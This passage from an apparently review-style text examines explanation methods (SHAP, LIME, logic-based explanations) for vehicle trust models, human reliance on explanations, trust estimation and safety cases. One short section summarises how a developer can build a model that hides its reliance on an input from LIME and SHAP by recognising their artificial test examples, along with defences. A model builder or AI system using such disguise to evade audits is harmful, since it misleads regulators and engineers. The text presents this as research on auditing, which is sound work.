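Nazat, Arreche and Abdallah (2024), in *On Evaluating Black-Box Explainable AI Methods for Enhancing Anomaly Detection*, published in the journal *Sensors*, compared SHAP and LIME on two driving datasets. One was VeReMi, cut down to six inputs: position and speed in three directions. The other, called Sensor, has 10,000 records with ten inputs, such as lane alignment and the order of messages. They trained six types of model on each and scored the explanations on six measures. These are the results for VeReMi:

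| Measure | What it records | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive accuracy | accuracy after retraining without the top four inputs (lower is better) | about 0.68 | 0.67, but 0.75 for the random forest |
| Sparsity | how far importance is concentrated in a few inputs | 0.63 to 0.95 | 0.56 to 0.65 |
| Stability | average overlap of the top three inputs between runs | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Efficiency | time to explain 50,000 random-forest decisions | 221 hours | 2.2 hours |
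| Robustness | top input for a model built to hide its reliance on the x-coordinate | a meaningless added input | the y-coordinate |
| Completeness | decisions that change when the top five inputs change | 80% of honest cases, 90% of false ones | 90% of both |

On the Sensor data, average stability was 0.72 for SHAP and 0.56 for LIME. Both methods had 100% completeness for honest cases, but for false cases SHAP had 90% and LIME 80%. Nazat and colleagues give SHAP three points, for descriptive accuracy, sparsity and stability, and LIME two, for efficiency and robustness, but give neither method the point for completeness.

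This total is a poor guide to faithfulness. About 67% of the VeReMi records were honest, and one of the six models, a support vector machine, was right 67% of the time, with a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 1. A model that labelled every record honest would get the same figures. Removing the support vector machine's top four inputs did not change its accuracy. It apparently gave the same answer whatever its inputs, yet SHAP received its best sparsity score, 0.95, and a perfect stability score for explaining it. The sparsity measure rescales importance so that the largest value is always 1, which can make a trivial influence look decisive.

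Some of the other measures are also easy to satisfy. On VeReMi, the completeness test changes five of the six inputs, so a poor ranking could do nearly as well as a good one. Two random choices of three inputs from six would overlap by half on average, so LIME's 0.56 is only slightly better than chance. Stability here means getting the same answer from repeated runs, and does not cover small changes to the message. An unfaithful explanation could do well on this measure, and on speed and length too.

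SHAP ranked the x-coordinate first for five of the six VeReMi models. As with Abburi and Jaekel's forest, this may mean the models learned where on the simulated map the attackers drove. The ranking may be the study's most useful finding for an engineer, though the study treats it as routine.

### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. They used the interviewees' descriptions of disagreement to define measures of it. Suppose SHAP's top three inputs, in order, are position, delivery and familiarity, and LIME's are position, familiarity and speed. Two of the three match, so "feature agreement" is 0.67. Only position has the same rank in both lists, so "rank agreement" is 0.33.

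One study compared six explanation methods on models for tabular, text and image data. For a network that classified news articles, rank agreement over the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely when both used large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Two methods that rank single pixels had a correlation of 0.001. Disagreement tended to be worse for models with more inputs, which is discouraging for networks that take raw messages as input.

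When Krishna and colleagues asked people how they resolved such conflicts, 86% of the responses described an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or admitted having no idea. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that asking which method is correct usually makes no sense, because each rests on different assumptions. The earlier weighted sum supports this view, since B's plausibility had a negative share against one baseline and a positive share against another. But the argument only helps if the investigator knows what each method measures, and it does not apply to disagreement caused by too few samples.

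*XALIGN* (2026) treats disagreement between explanation methods as a reason to look more closely, since it may point to interacting inputs, a sharp decision boundary or a lack of data. It treats agreement as a sign that an explanation is robust, but two methods can make the same mistake if both test a network on messages that could not occur.

Retraining causes another kind of disagreement. If a position jump and an impossible speed nearly always occur together, one training run may produce a network that relies on the jump, and the next an equally accurate network that relies on the speed. A ranking of these inputs that is faithful to each network has to change between them, so it cannot be stable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no ranking of such inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once, where "complete" means that the ranking has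 no ties.

In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had importance rankings that were unstable under retraining. Averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models reduced reversals to below 1%, but required reporting some inputs as tied. This result applies to a model's overall ranking of its inputs, so it matters to a manufacturer that retrains its network every month and describes what the network relies on. It matters less to a crash investigator, who wants to explain one decision by one particular network.

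### What a share cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit that applies even to one fixed network. The theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP. Here, a method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the score and the baseline average. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects, each input's share depends only on that input's own effect.

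An investigator cannot always tell from a SHAP share how a network responds to an input. For example, three networks might have plausibility as their only input, with messages spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first outputs the plausibility itself, the second outputs 1 minus the plausibility, and the third always outputs 0.5. For a message with a plausibility of 0.5, all three give a score of 0.5, which is also their average, so SHAP gives plausibility a share of zero in each. But a slightly higher plausibility would raise the score in the first network, lower it in the second and leave it unchanged in the third.

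The theorem applies under these conditions:

- The investigator wants to know how the score responds when one input varies within some range around its current value.
- The baseline includes values of that input outside the range.
- The possible models are flexible enough to behave one way inside the range and another way outside it, as neural networks of reasonable size are.
- She has only the attribution to go on.

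Under these conditions, no way of using the attribution to tell any two kinds of behaviour apart is reliably better than guessing. The worst-case probabilities of recognising each kind add up to at most 1, which is also what tossing a coin achieves.

Worst cases may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used attributions to judge whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost every test. LIME, which concentrates on the area around the example, did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

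This theorem shows that people cannot safely use the shares SHAP calculates to predict what a change in the input would do. It does not cover very simple models, such as weighted sums, and it does not show that SHAP calculates the shares wrongly. Caraker and colleagues mistakenly describe it as proving that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP has both.

The remedy is to change the input and rerun the network. Bilodeau and colleagues give the chance of detecting an effect of at least ε within a distance δ, using n random trials, as

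1 − (1 − 2ε ÷ (L × δ))ⁿ,

where L is the fastest rate at which the score can change. With L = 1, five trials within 0.05 of the current value have at least a 92% chance of detecting an effect of 0.01. Varying ten inputs together takes about 20,000 trials for a chance above 90%. That is manageable for a small trust network after a crash, but the number grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

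### Models built to mislead, and better baselines

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a dishonest developer can build a model that depends on one input while LIME and SHAP attribute its outputs to harmless ones. This works because both methods test the model on artificial examples, which it can treat differently from real ones. The result should worry a car maker that buys a trust model and can only send it messages and read the scores, but there is little risk for engineers who explain a network they trained themselves.

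The disguise in the VeReMi test was also incomplete. SHAP and LIME both ranked the wrong input first, but the x-coordinate still tended to come second or third when Nazat and colleagues repeated the test, so a careful auditor could have noticed it.

More realistic artificial examples make such a disguise harder. *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (2021) generates these examples from a model of the real data, and the survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) describes similar ways to fill in SHAP's missing inputs. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) instead looks for signs that a model treats the artificial examples as unusual. It found SHAP easier to defend than LIME because SHAP's examples are already more realistic. A car maker could avoid much of the problem by requiring access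 to the model's weights and training data in its contract with the supplier.

Realistic examples also help with models that were not built to mislead, but they can make SHAP assign importance to an input the network ignores, as happened earlier with the implied speed. An engineer who wants to know which inputs the network uses may therefore prefer unrealistic examples.

Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method depends on assumptions, and they offer a ten-item checklist for reporting them. In practice, reporting the assumptions narrows an explanation to a claim that an investigator can check. For example, "A refused B because of its position" becomes "compared with this set of honest messages, B's plausibility lowered its score by 0.09".

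### Inputs that guarantee the decision

Logic-based explanations do without shares. They name inputs whose current values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other inputs take. If f is the decision to accept or refuse, a set of inputs S is sufficient for message x when

f(x′) = f(x) for every possible message x′ that matches x on S.

An abductive explanation, or sufficient reason, is a set of inputs whose values guarantee the model's output. Removing any input from the set would lose that guarantee.

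In the additive model described earlier, the constant is 0.5, B's plausibility of 0.6 contributed −0.9, and A refuses when the score is below 0.6. Even if delivery and familiarity contributed their maximums of +0.4 and +0.3, the total would be 0.3 and the score 0.57, so B's plausibility guarantees refusal by itself.

Now suppose B's plausibility is 0.7 and contributes −0.5, while its delivery contributes +0.3 and its familiarity −0.1. The total is 0.2 and the score is 0.55, so A still refuses. A program can find the explanation by letting the inputs vary one at a time:

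1. If delivery can take any value, the highest possible total is 0.3 and the score is 0.57. Refusal is still certain, so delivery is unnecessary.
2. If familiarity can vary as well, the total can reach 0.7 and the score 0.67. A might accept, so the program fixes familiarity at its actual value again.
3. If plausibility can vary along with delivery, a value of 0.8 is enough to raise the score to 0.65, so the program fixes plausibility again too.

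The explanation is that B's plausibility and familiarity together guarantee refusal.

An input that appears in no such explanation is, in a precise sense, irrelevant to the decision. Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva showed in 2024 that exact Shapley values can still rank irrelevant inputs above relevant ones. For example, a network might give 0.55 to any message with a position jump. Without a jump, it gives 0.7 to a familiar sender and 0.1 to an unfamiliar one. The four combinations of jump and familiarity are equally common. B is familiar and its position has jumped, so it scores 0.55 and A refuses.

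The jump guarantees that refusal, and when the jump is present, familiarity affects neither the decision nor the score. But SHAP assigns a share of 0 to the jump and +0.075 to familiarity. Learning about the jump raises the expected score from 0.475 to 0.55 if nothing else is known, but lowers it from 0.625 to 0.55 if A already knows that B is familiar. SHAP averages these two changes, so they cancel.

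An investigator who reads "jump: 0" will almost certainly take it to mean that the jump did not matter, even though SHAP's shares were never meant to show what guarantees a decision. Marques-Silva and colleagues have proposed dividing up a different quantity, which is 1 if the known inputs guarantee the decision and 0 otherwise. In this example, the jump would then get the whole share.

Logic-based explanations take a lot of computation for large models. A program can check a decision tree quickly, and for an additive model it only has to add up the best cases. For a random forest or a neural network, it has to prove that no combination of the free inputs changes the decision, and the time known exact methods take can grow exponentially with the model's size. A network with 80 inputs may need 80 such proofs, and finding the smallest sufficient set is harder still.

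Shahaf Bassan and colleagues published a way to shorten this computation in 2025. Their program replaces the network with a much smaller one, built so that any set of input features sufficient for the small network is also sufficient for the original. If the small network is too crude to yield a short explanation, the program enlarges it step by step. *Extending XReason*, also from 2025, extended a logic-based tool to LightGBM's boosted trees and tested it on attacks in network traffic. Both methods can still take exponential time in the worst case.

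The guarantee can also be stricter than an investigator needs. It covers every possible message, including ones that no car could send, so the explanation for a large network may include most of the inputs. Engineers can shorten the explanation by ruling out impossible messages or considering only those close to B's, but the guarantee then holds only within those limits. The guarantee also covers only how the model behaves, not whether its decisions are right. If A's network rejects every sender with a high identity number, a logic-based explanation will identify that number with certainty as the reason A ignored B's warning, even though the warning was true.

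### Who should see the reasons

Explanations of any kind, not only counterfactuals, can help an attacker. More faithful explanations reveal more about the model, and someone who collects enough exact ones could build a working copy of it. Logic-based explanations are especially risky to reveal because they identify a set of inputs that guarantees acceptance, which is useful to anyone who can imitate those inputs.

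Secrecy also has drawbacks. The owner of a car with a damaged GPS sensor needs to know that other vehicles are rejecting its position reports, and outside researchers cannot find a shortcut in a model they cannot examine. Secrecy may also protect less than engineers hope, since an attacker can buy a car with the same trust model and experiment on it. Designers should assume that attackers will eventually learn the main criteria, and prefer evidence that is hard to fake even for someone who knows the criteria, such as confirmation from A's own radar.

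A reasonable compromise is to give different people different amounts of detail. Crash investigators and safety auditors could get the network, the recorded inputs and the full explanation. The sender could get a broad category, such as "position inconsistent with other evidence", without the threshold or the margin. After a delay, manufacturers could publish figures on which kinds of evidence their models rely on, without individual cases. An attacker would still learn something from the broad category, but usually no more than from noticing that nearby cars had stopped responding.

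## What explanations do for the people who rely on them

An explanation can be faithful to a model without helping its reader decide well. Suppose an analyst at the authority that investigates misbehaviour reports must decide whether to revoke B's certificates after A's trust model has judged that B sends false positions. Her reliance on the model is appropriate if she accepts its judgement when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of people assessing tutors' feedback, notes that people frequently follow a machine that is wrong or ignore one that is right.

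Trusting an automated system too much or too little can kill people. *Trust in AI* (Shen, 2022) gives an example of each. The pilots of Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 kept relying on the autopilot after an altimeter had failed, and the plane crashed. The captain of the cruise ship Costa Concordia left the navigation computer's route, and the ship hit a reef.

### Why a rise in trust is not success

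Suppose the analyst reviews 100 of the model's judgements, 80 of which are right. Here are some invented results:

| | Right judgements accepted (of 80) | Wrong judgements overruled (of 20) | Appropriate decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 60 | 12 | 72 |
| With explanations | 66 | 4 | 70 |
| Accepting everything | 80 | 0 | 80 |

With explanations, the analyst accepts 82 judgements instead of 68 and would probably report more trust in the model, but she makes more mistakes. The bottom row shows that the total can also mislead. An analyst who accepts everything without looking gets the best total because the model is usually right, but she never catches the errors she is employed to catch.

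Most research on explanations has measured whether people say they trust a system, which is even further removed from whether they make good decisions. *Whether to trust* (Frame, Stothart and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes declared trust, which is what people say, from demonstrated trust, which is what they act on, and deserved trust, which depends on whether acting on the advice turned out well. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust. Explainability therefore accounts for about 4% (0.20 squared) of the variation in trust. Sixty of the 90 studies used surveys and questionnaires, so the result is mainly about declared trust. It doesn't show whether the systems deserved more or less trust.

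In *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, Miller (2022) argues that a good explanation of a poor model should reduce trust. A study can detect this only if the researchers vary how trustworthy the machine is. Miller also requires a task with a measurable result, a real penalty for misplaced trust, and a choice about whether to rely on the machine. In one design that meets these conditions, participants are introduced to a better and a worse version of a machine, with explanations of both. They then choose which version will handle each new task before seeing its answer. If the explanations work, participants should choose the better version more often than they would without explanations.

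### Whether trust needs interpretability at all

Shen argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust in a model. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A trained model is a fixed function that always gives the same output for the same input. It has no motives, so whether to trust it depends only on how it will behave.
2. People trust a model to do something in particular. Shen calls this a contract, which specifies the data the model will meet, its tasks and what counts as success.
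3. To estimate whether the model will fulfil the contract, people need evidence about its behaviour.
4. Anyone who can run the model at will can collect such evidence, whatever is inside the model. Interpretability is therefore unnecessary.
5. Knowing how a complicated model works does not settle how it will behave. Programmers test code that they can read, and doctors want trials of a drug even when the theory behind it is good. Interpretability is therefore insufficient, and running the model is necessary.

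Everyday experience supports much of this. Doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and patients who at first check their pulse after getting a pacemaker gradually learn to trust the device.

The claim about fixed functions does not always hold for vehicles. If A adjusts its trust threshold by Q-learning, a test is informative only about the threshold A was using at the time. Retraining the network also makes earlier tests outdated.

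A bigger difficulty is getting enough evidence from running a model. An engineer can run A's network on any message she likes, but she does not have the messages that next year's attackers will send. Shen recognises this problem and concedes that testing can take enormous effort. Shen also separates cases where people can test a model on data from the contract from cases where they must infer its behaviour from substitutes. Trust models for vehicles mostly fall into the second, harder group, because their designers have little except simulated attacks.

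Running a model is not always necessary. Shen allows that reading it may be enough when both the model and the contract are simple. For example, an engineer can work out everything that a weighted sum of three metrics will do without running it.

A more important reply is that people may need explanations to find a system's faults, even if they may not need them to rely on it. Shen makes this case well with the example of an image classifier that identified chocolate sauce by detecting spoons. Someone who learns this can predict, without testing new pictures, that the classifier will probably fail on sauce without a spoon. One bad reason is enough to show where a model will go wrong, but a model can have dozens of sensible reasons and still fail.

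One example is the random forest that used a car's temporary identity. Test data from the same simulator would contain the same quirk in its numbering, so a good test score would not reveal the problem, but the identity stands out in a list of influential inputs. Shen answers that behavioural tests can find faults too, and an engineer could change the identity and see whether the model's output changes. But the engineer would first need a reason to suspect the identity, which the list provides. SHAP and LIME also run the model on altered inputs, so the disagreement is partly about which experiments are worth running.

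Finding a fault in a model before release is different from noticing that one of its judgements is wrong. Most experiments with human participants concern the second task.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received advice either as one answer that combined several kinds of data or as a separate answer for each kind. Adding explanations in ordinary language raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points for the combined answer and 3.8 for the separate answers. But when the advice was wrong, people overruled it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, so the gain came from accepting good advice more often. The difference in overruling was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a 31% fall in the odds of overruling bad advice to a 20% rise, which makes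 a large improvement in catching errors unlikely.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw only a prediction relied on it more when it was correct, so they had some sense of when to believe it. Explanations written by a language model increased reliance, but much of the increase came when the prediction was wrong, and overall accuracy hardly changed. This analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating, but its findings fit the other results.

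In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered difficult questions and could revise their responses after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing an explanation. They were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% with the AI's answer and 48.8% after the explanation, although their confidence rose. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they might have done much better by copying it. The published test statistics imply only about 27 participants, and the explanation always came after they had responded to the AI's answer, which may have limited how much it could help.

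Results from medicine are more encouraging. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 76 dermatologists each judged 16 magnified images of melanomas and harmless moles. They first judged the images with only the AI's diagnosis to help them, then again with an explanation that named the features behind the diagnosis and marked where they were. The AI was a concept bottleneck model trained on features that dermatologists had labelled.

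The dermatologists' balanced accuracy, which averages their success rates on melanomas and on moles, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. That is about one more correct diagnosis in every 36 images if the two kinds are equally common. The effect size was 0.29 standard deviations, which is usually considered small. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Since everyone saw the images a second time with the explanations, some of the gain may come from having another look. The overall figure also does not separate accepting correct diagnoses from rejecting wrong ones.

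Reviews of medical research are similarly mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* counted 33 assessments of clinicians' trust or confidence, 24 of which found an increase. Diagnostic performance improved in 23 of 34 studies. The size of the benefit is hard to judge from these counts, and some of the studies tested the explanation together with the AI's advice. In one, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with an AI system that included explanations, but the advice may have produced most of that gain. Another study found that trust fell because the explanations marked the wrong parts of the image. If higher trust counts as success, this result is a failure, though the clinicians may have been right to trust the system less.

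The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* concludes that explanations often raise clinicians' trust without making it more appropriate, and can lead them to accept wrong advice. It also found studies in which explanations made clinicians trust wrong recommendations less. *AI Knows Best?* mentions an experiment outside medicine in which causal explanations helped people recognise that an AI was unreliable.

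One plausible reason for the difference is that readers can check some explanations but not others. A dermatologist who reads that a mole has an irregular border can look at the border. Someone who does not know the answer to a hard question may have no way to test a fluent argument for a wrong answer. The analyst investigating B could use the recorded messages to check a claim that its position jumped 40 metres, but she could do nothing with a statement that DATA_3 contributed −0.64.

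Checking explanations against expectations has a drawback. Frame and colleagues point out that a learned model that outperforms experts must sometimes give different answers from theirs, because it has found relationships they did not know about. An analyst who accepts only explanations that match her beliefs will overrule the model in some of the cases where she could have learned from it.

### Seconds to spare, or days

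None of these experiments put people in a moving car, where the time it takes to read an explanation matters. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* started timing people's responses only after the whole explanation had appeared on the screen, but a driver would have to decide while the text was appearing. At four words a second, a 20-word explanation takes five seconds to read, and a car doing 108 km/h travels 150 metres in that time.

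Chanda and colleagues also tracked the dermatologists' eyes, which stopped on more points when the dermatologists disagreed with the AI. The researchers take this as a sign of greater mental effort. If drivers react the same way, an explanation would require the most attention when the driver most needs to look at the road. A short signal that prompts an action, such as "stopped car ahead, unconfirmed", seems better suited to that moment. The driver could look for the reasons after stopping.

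The analyst has hours or days to check the recorded messages, rerun the network with a different position, or ask whether other cars saw B. For her, an explanation can be a list of things to investigate, and she does not have to find it convincing.

Frame and colleagues tried another way to direct attention, in a three-month pilot with ten healthy adults who wanted to sleep better. A learned model and a set of rules checked by sleep experts each recommended changes, using the same data and the same goal. A chart showed each participant where the two agreed and where accepting the learned recommendation would take a "leap of faith". Ten people are too few to establish that this improves decisions, but the analyst could similarly pass quickly over cases where A's network and a handwritten formula agree, and spend her time on the rest. She would miss errors they share, so she should still check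 a random sample of the cases where they agree.

Researchers could test whether explanations help analysts by following Miller's design. They would train one network normally and another that relies on temporary identities, then let analysts examine explanations of both. If the explanations are useful, analysts would reject the second network more often, even if its test score was higher.

### Estimating how much a person trusts the machine

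Some researchers want the machine to estimate a person's trust and respond to it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes showing supporting explanations when a user's trust is low. This is meant to help people reject good advice less often without an equal increase in how often they accept bad advice, and to help them do better than they would if every answer came with an explanation. The machine would need to detect when trust was low, and repeatedly asking people how much they trust it would interrupt their work.

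The simplest models resemble the beta score that one vehicle keeps for another. Guo and Yang developed a personalised version in 2020, which represents a person's trust with a beta distribution and learns its settings by Bayesian inference. Here is a simplified illustration. If every success counts as 1 and every failure as w, a person's trust after r successes and s failures is

(r + 1) ÷ (r + ws + 2).

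Training sets w for each person, and an engineer can read it directly as how strongly a failure lowers that person's trust. After eight successes and one failure, trust is 9 ÷ 11 = 0.82 for someone with w = 1 and 9 ÷ 13 = 0.69 for someone with w = 3.

Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, write that probabilistic models can obscure the relationships between variables, though this would hardly apply to a model as small as the one above. They instead used a formula close to

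next trust = a × current trust + b × performance + c,

with one set of values for a, b and c when performance is below expectations and another when it is not. Further rules keep trust between 0% and 100%.

Williams and colleagues tested the model on 51 people who supervised simulated robots searching for 30 survivors. They defined performance as the recent rate of finding survivors minus half the average rate so far. Participants reported each rise or fall in their trust in steps of five percentage points. The researchers fitted the model to each person's first session and tested it on the second.

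They then sorted people into three groups by their two values of a, which sets how much trust carries over from one step to the next. About 59% were "ambivalent", with nearly the same a whether performance was good or bad. Their trust still responded asymmetrically, because their b was 24.2 when performance was below expectations and 8.88 otherwise. Another 33% were "pessimistic", quick to lose trust and slow to regain it, and 8%, or about four people, were "optimistic". A single model for everyone had a larger worst-case error than the group models. The models for the pessimistic and optimistic groups also had smaller worst-case errors than the individual models. Williams and colleagues attribute this to individual models fitting one session too closely.

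Because the model is readable, a reader can see that b is negative for the pessimistic group in both sets of values, which means that at any given level of trust, better performance predicts lower trust at the next step. People are unlikely to behave this way, and the result may come from the small sample or the way the researchers measured performance. A neural network could have learned the same relationship without anyone noticing.

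### Reading trust from the brain and skin

In *A Classification Model for Sensing Human Trust in Machines*, Akash, Hu and colleagues (2018) tried to detect trust without asking people about it. They recorded participants' electrical brain activity and skin conductance while the participants decided whether to trust each report from a simulated car's obstacle sensor. The sensor was always right in some trials and right half the time in others. After each decision, participants learned whether they had chosen correctly.

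The researchers extracted 149 features from each one-second window of 45 people's recordings and trained a separate classifier for each person. Average accuracy was 71.22% when all the classifiers used the same 12 features, and 78.55% when features were chosen separately for each person, with between four and five features on average.

The classifiers may have detected surprise, or the effort of dealing with a bad sensor, rather than trust. Akash and colleagues labelled every window from the reliable trials "trust" and every window from the faulty trials "distrust", whatever the participant had chosen. They justified this with an online experiment in which people's average responses followed the sensor's reliability, but an individual's responses may differ from the average.

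The accuracy figures are probably too high as well. The reliable and faulty trials came in separate blocks, so anything that changed slowly during the session, such as tiredness, could help a person's classifier tell them apart. Neighbouring windows overlapped by half, and the researchers split the windows at random into training and test data, so the same stretch of recording could appear in both. For the personalised version, they chose the features using the same recordings they used to measure accuracy.

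An engineer would also struggle to use an explanation of such a classifier. "Mean frequency at electrode C4" has an exact definition, but nobody can learn from it why the person stopped trusting the car.

### Predicting trust from questionnaires

Surveys provide inputs that people can understand. Ayoub, Yang and Zhou (2020), in *Modeling Dispositional and Initial learned Trust in Automated Vehicles*, used answers from 1,054 people to predict whether they would trust an automated vehicle. The 23 features included knowledge, driving experience and perceived risk. Kaufman, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Trust In Autonomous Vehicles*, surveyed 1,457 young adults with an average age of 20.7 and used 130 features, including personality and driving style. Both teams used SHAP to explain their best model.

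Ayoub and colleagues repeat the familiar claim that machine learning predicts better at the price of explainability. The two sets of results suggest that the price buys little. The figures are percentages, with plain accuracy for Ayoub and colleagues and balanced accuracy for Kaufman and colleagues:

| Model | Ayoub and colleagues | Kaufman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 83.1 | 84.0 |
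| Linear support vector machine | 84.4 | 84.0 |
| Single decision tree | 83.5 | 80.0 |
| Random forest | 83.1 | 85.8 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 85.5 | 82.5 |

Boosted trees were the most accurate model in the first survey but did worse than logistic regression in the second, where a random forest was the most accurate. The linear support vector machine, which is a weighted sum with a cut-off, came within 1.1 points of the best model in the first survey and 1.8 in the second. Accuracy in the second survey typically varied by about two points between one part of the data and another, so the random forest's lead is not reliable. Neither team tried an additive model, which might have closed the gap.

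SHAP ranked perceived benefit and perceived risk highest in the survey by Ayoub and colleagues, and the overall balance of risks and benefits highest in the one by Kaufman and colleagues. The forest in the Kaufman study still scored 84.6% with only the risk and benefit questions, and fell to 73.8% without them. These results are less informative than they look, because the risk and benefit questions cover nearly the same ground as some of the statements used to measure trust. Kaufman and colleagues measured it by agreement with ten statements, including that using an autonomous vehicle would be a good idea and that it would be dangerous.

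### What predicts trust need not cause it

Even a faithful explanation of these models shows only what they use to predict trust. Kaufman and colleagues warn that age may predict trust only because it is correlated with familiarity and technical knowledge, so a designer who focuses on age could overlook those factors.

The same caution applies to experience with automated vehicles. Ayoub and colleagues recommend that manufacturers let more people try the vehicles, partly because people who saw little benefit in them trusted them more if they had ridden in one. But people who saw great benefits trusted them less if they had ridden in one. Both findings compare people who had ridden in one with people who hadn't, so neither shows how a ride would change a person's trust.

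Suppose there are 100 enthusiasts, 80% of whom trust the vehicles, and 100 sceptics, 30% of whom do. Sixty enthusiasts and 20 sceptics have taken a ride, and the ride changed nobody's mind. Of the 80 riders, 54 trust the vehicles, or 68%. Of the 120 people who haven't taken a ride, 56 do, or 47%. A model would learn that experience predicts trust, and SHAP could correctly show that the model used it, but a manufacturer would not increase trust by giving everyone a ride. To find out whether rides increase trust, researchers would have to offer them to people at random.

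A machine that acts on its estimates faces this problem every time it chooses a response. It also needs a sensible goal. Akash and colleagues suggest that mistaking trust for distrust would arguably do no harm, because their system would aim to enhance trust. But a car that made this mistake might reassure a driver who already trusted it too much. Williams and colleagues aim to guide trust towards an appropriate level, which requires the car to estimate its own reliability as well as the driver's trust. When ice covers its sensor, for example, the car should try to reduce the driver's trust.

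## What safety assurance and the law require

Before vehicle A goes on sale, an approval authority has to decide whether the car, including its trust model, is safe enough. Engineers can present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British law has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people.

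*Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (Tate, 2021), written for the US Defense Department, uses the broader term "assurance case". Tate calls a system trustworthy if it dependably does its job and avoids doing harm when people use it correctly, and if the people who work with it dependably use it correctly. It is "assured" only when the authorities also have enough justified confidence in it to permit its use. A car can be trustworthy before anyone can show that it is. Tate compares this to the early days of civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it could support.

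### A safety case for vehicle A

The main claim might be that on motorways and rural roads, at up to 108 km/h, A's decisions about hazard warnings do not create an unacceptable risk of death or serious injury. The case would also state its assumptions, for example that A checks every signature and that at most a tenth of nearby vehicles are attackers. Engineers then divide the main claim into smaller ones that they can support separately:

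| Claim | Main evidence | What an explanation can add |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers know how a wrong trust decision could injure someone | hazard analysis | occasionally, a hazard nobody had listed |
| A rarely rejects true warnings or accepts false ones | tests on road recordings and new simulated attacks | ideas for further tests |
| The model relies on evidence about the warning, not on quirks of its training data | explanations, confirmed by changing the inputs | much of the support |
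| A decides in time | timing on the car's own computer in heavy traffic | nothing |
| A broken sensor or radio does not cause a dangerous decision | fault analysis and tests with deliberate faults | which inputs the score depends on |
| A wrong score does limited harm | runtime limits | nothing |
| Investigators can reconstruct a decision | replays of recorded decisions | a readable summary of the replay |

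Testing can put a number on how often A rejects true warnings. Suppose the target is fewer than one in 10,000. If A accepts every true warning in a test of n independent ones, engineers can be 95% confident of meeting the target once

(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ < 0.05,

which takes about 30,000 warnings. If A rejects one of them, the test has to grow to about 47,000. The calculation assumes that the test warnings resemble those A will meet on the road. Xu and colleagues note that extreme weather and other unusual conditions expose weaknesses in models developed in simulation, and suggest combining simulations with physical test sites. For false warnings the assumption is even harder to defend, because attackers choose what to send.

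Explanations help most with the claim about quirks, because a large SHAP share for B's temporary identity would reveal a fault. Even if the share were small, the engineers would need to change the identity in thousands of messages and check that A's decisions stay the same, because a small share would not rule out a fault.

Fault analysis covers causes that an explanation of the network would miss. It starts from a dangerous outcome, such as A ignoring a true warning, and works back to all its possible causes, including a lost message, a frozen radar reading, corrupted network weights or a bad learned pattern. If the radar has frozen, SHAP might faithfully attribute B's low score to a conflict with the radar without revealing that the reading was ten seconds old.

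Runtime limits make safety depend less on the trust score. Suppose A starts braking half a second after it sees an obstacle, then slows at 6 m/s². It needs 90 metres to stop from 108 km/h but only 43 metres from 72 km/h. If A's sensors can see 50 metres into the bend, limiting it to 72 km/h there lets it stop for a stationary car even if it has wrongly rejected B's warning. Engineers can justify this limit without examining the network's internals, although they also have to consider the traffic behind A.

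Different audiences need different evidence of safety. Tate recalls that when American Airlines returned the Boeing 737 Max to service, it publicised that its president and the captain's wife were on the first flight. That may have reassured passengers, but it was irrelevant to regulators. A plot of SHAP values in a safety case could similarly reassure people without giving regulators useful evidence if nobody has tested whether it is faithful to the model.

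A safety case also goes out of date. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) sets out conditions for relying on software that nobody fully understands, including stated assumptions, visible unknowns, evidence that others can inspect, a responsible person, and upkeep as the system changes. For A, the claims about errors and quirks would need to be reassessed if the network were retrained, and a rise in the number of attackers would invalidate an assumption even if the network stayed the same.

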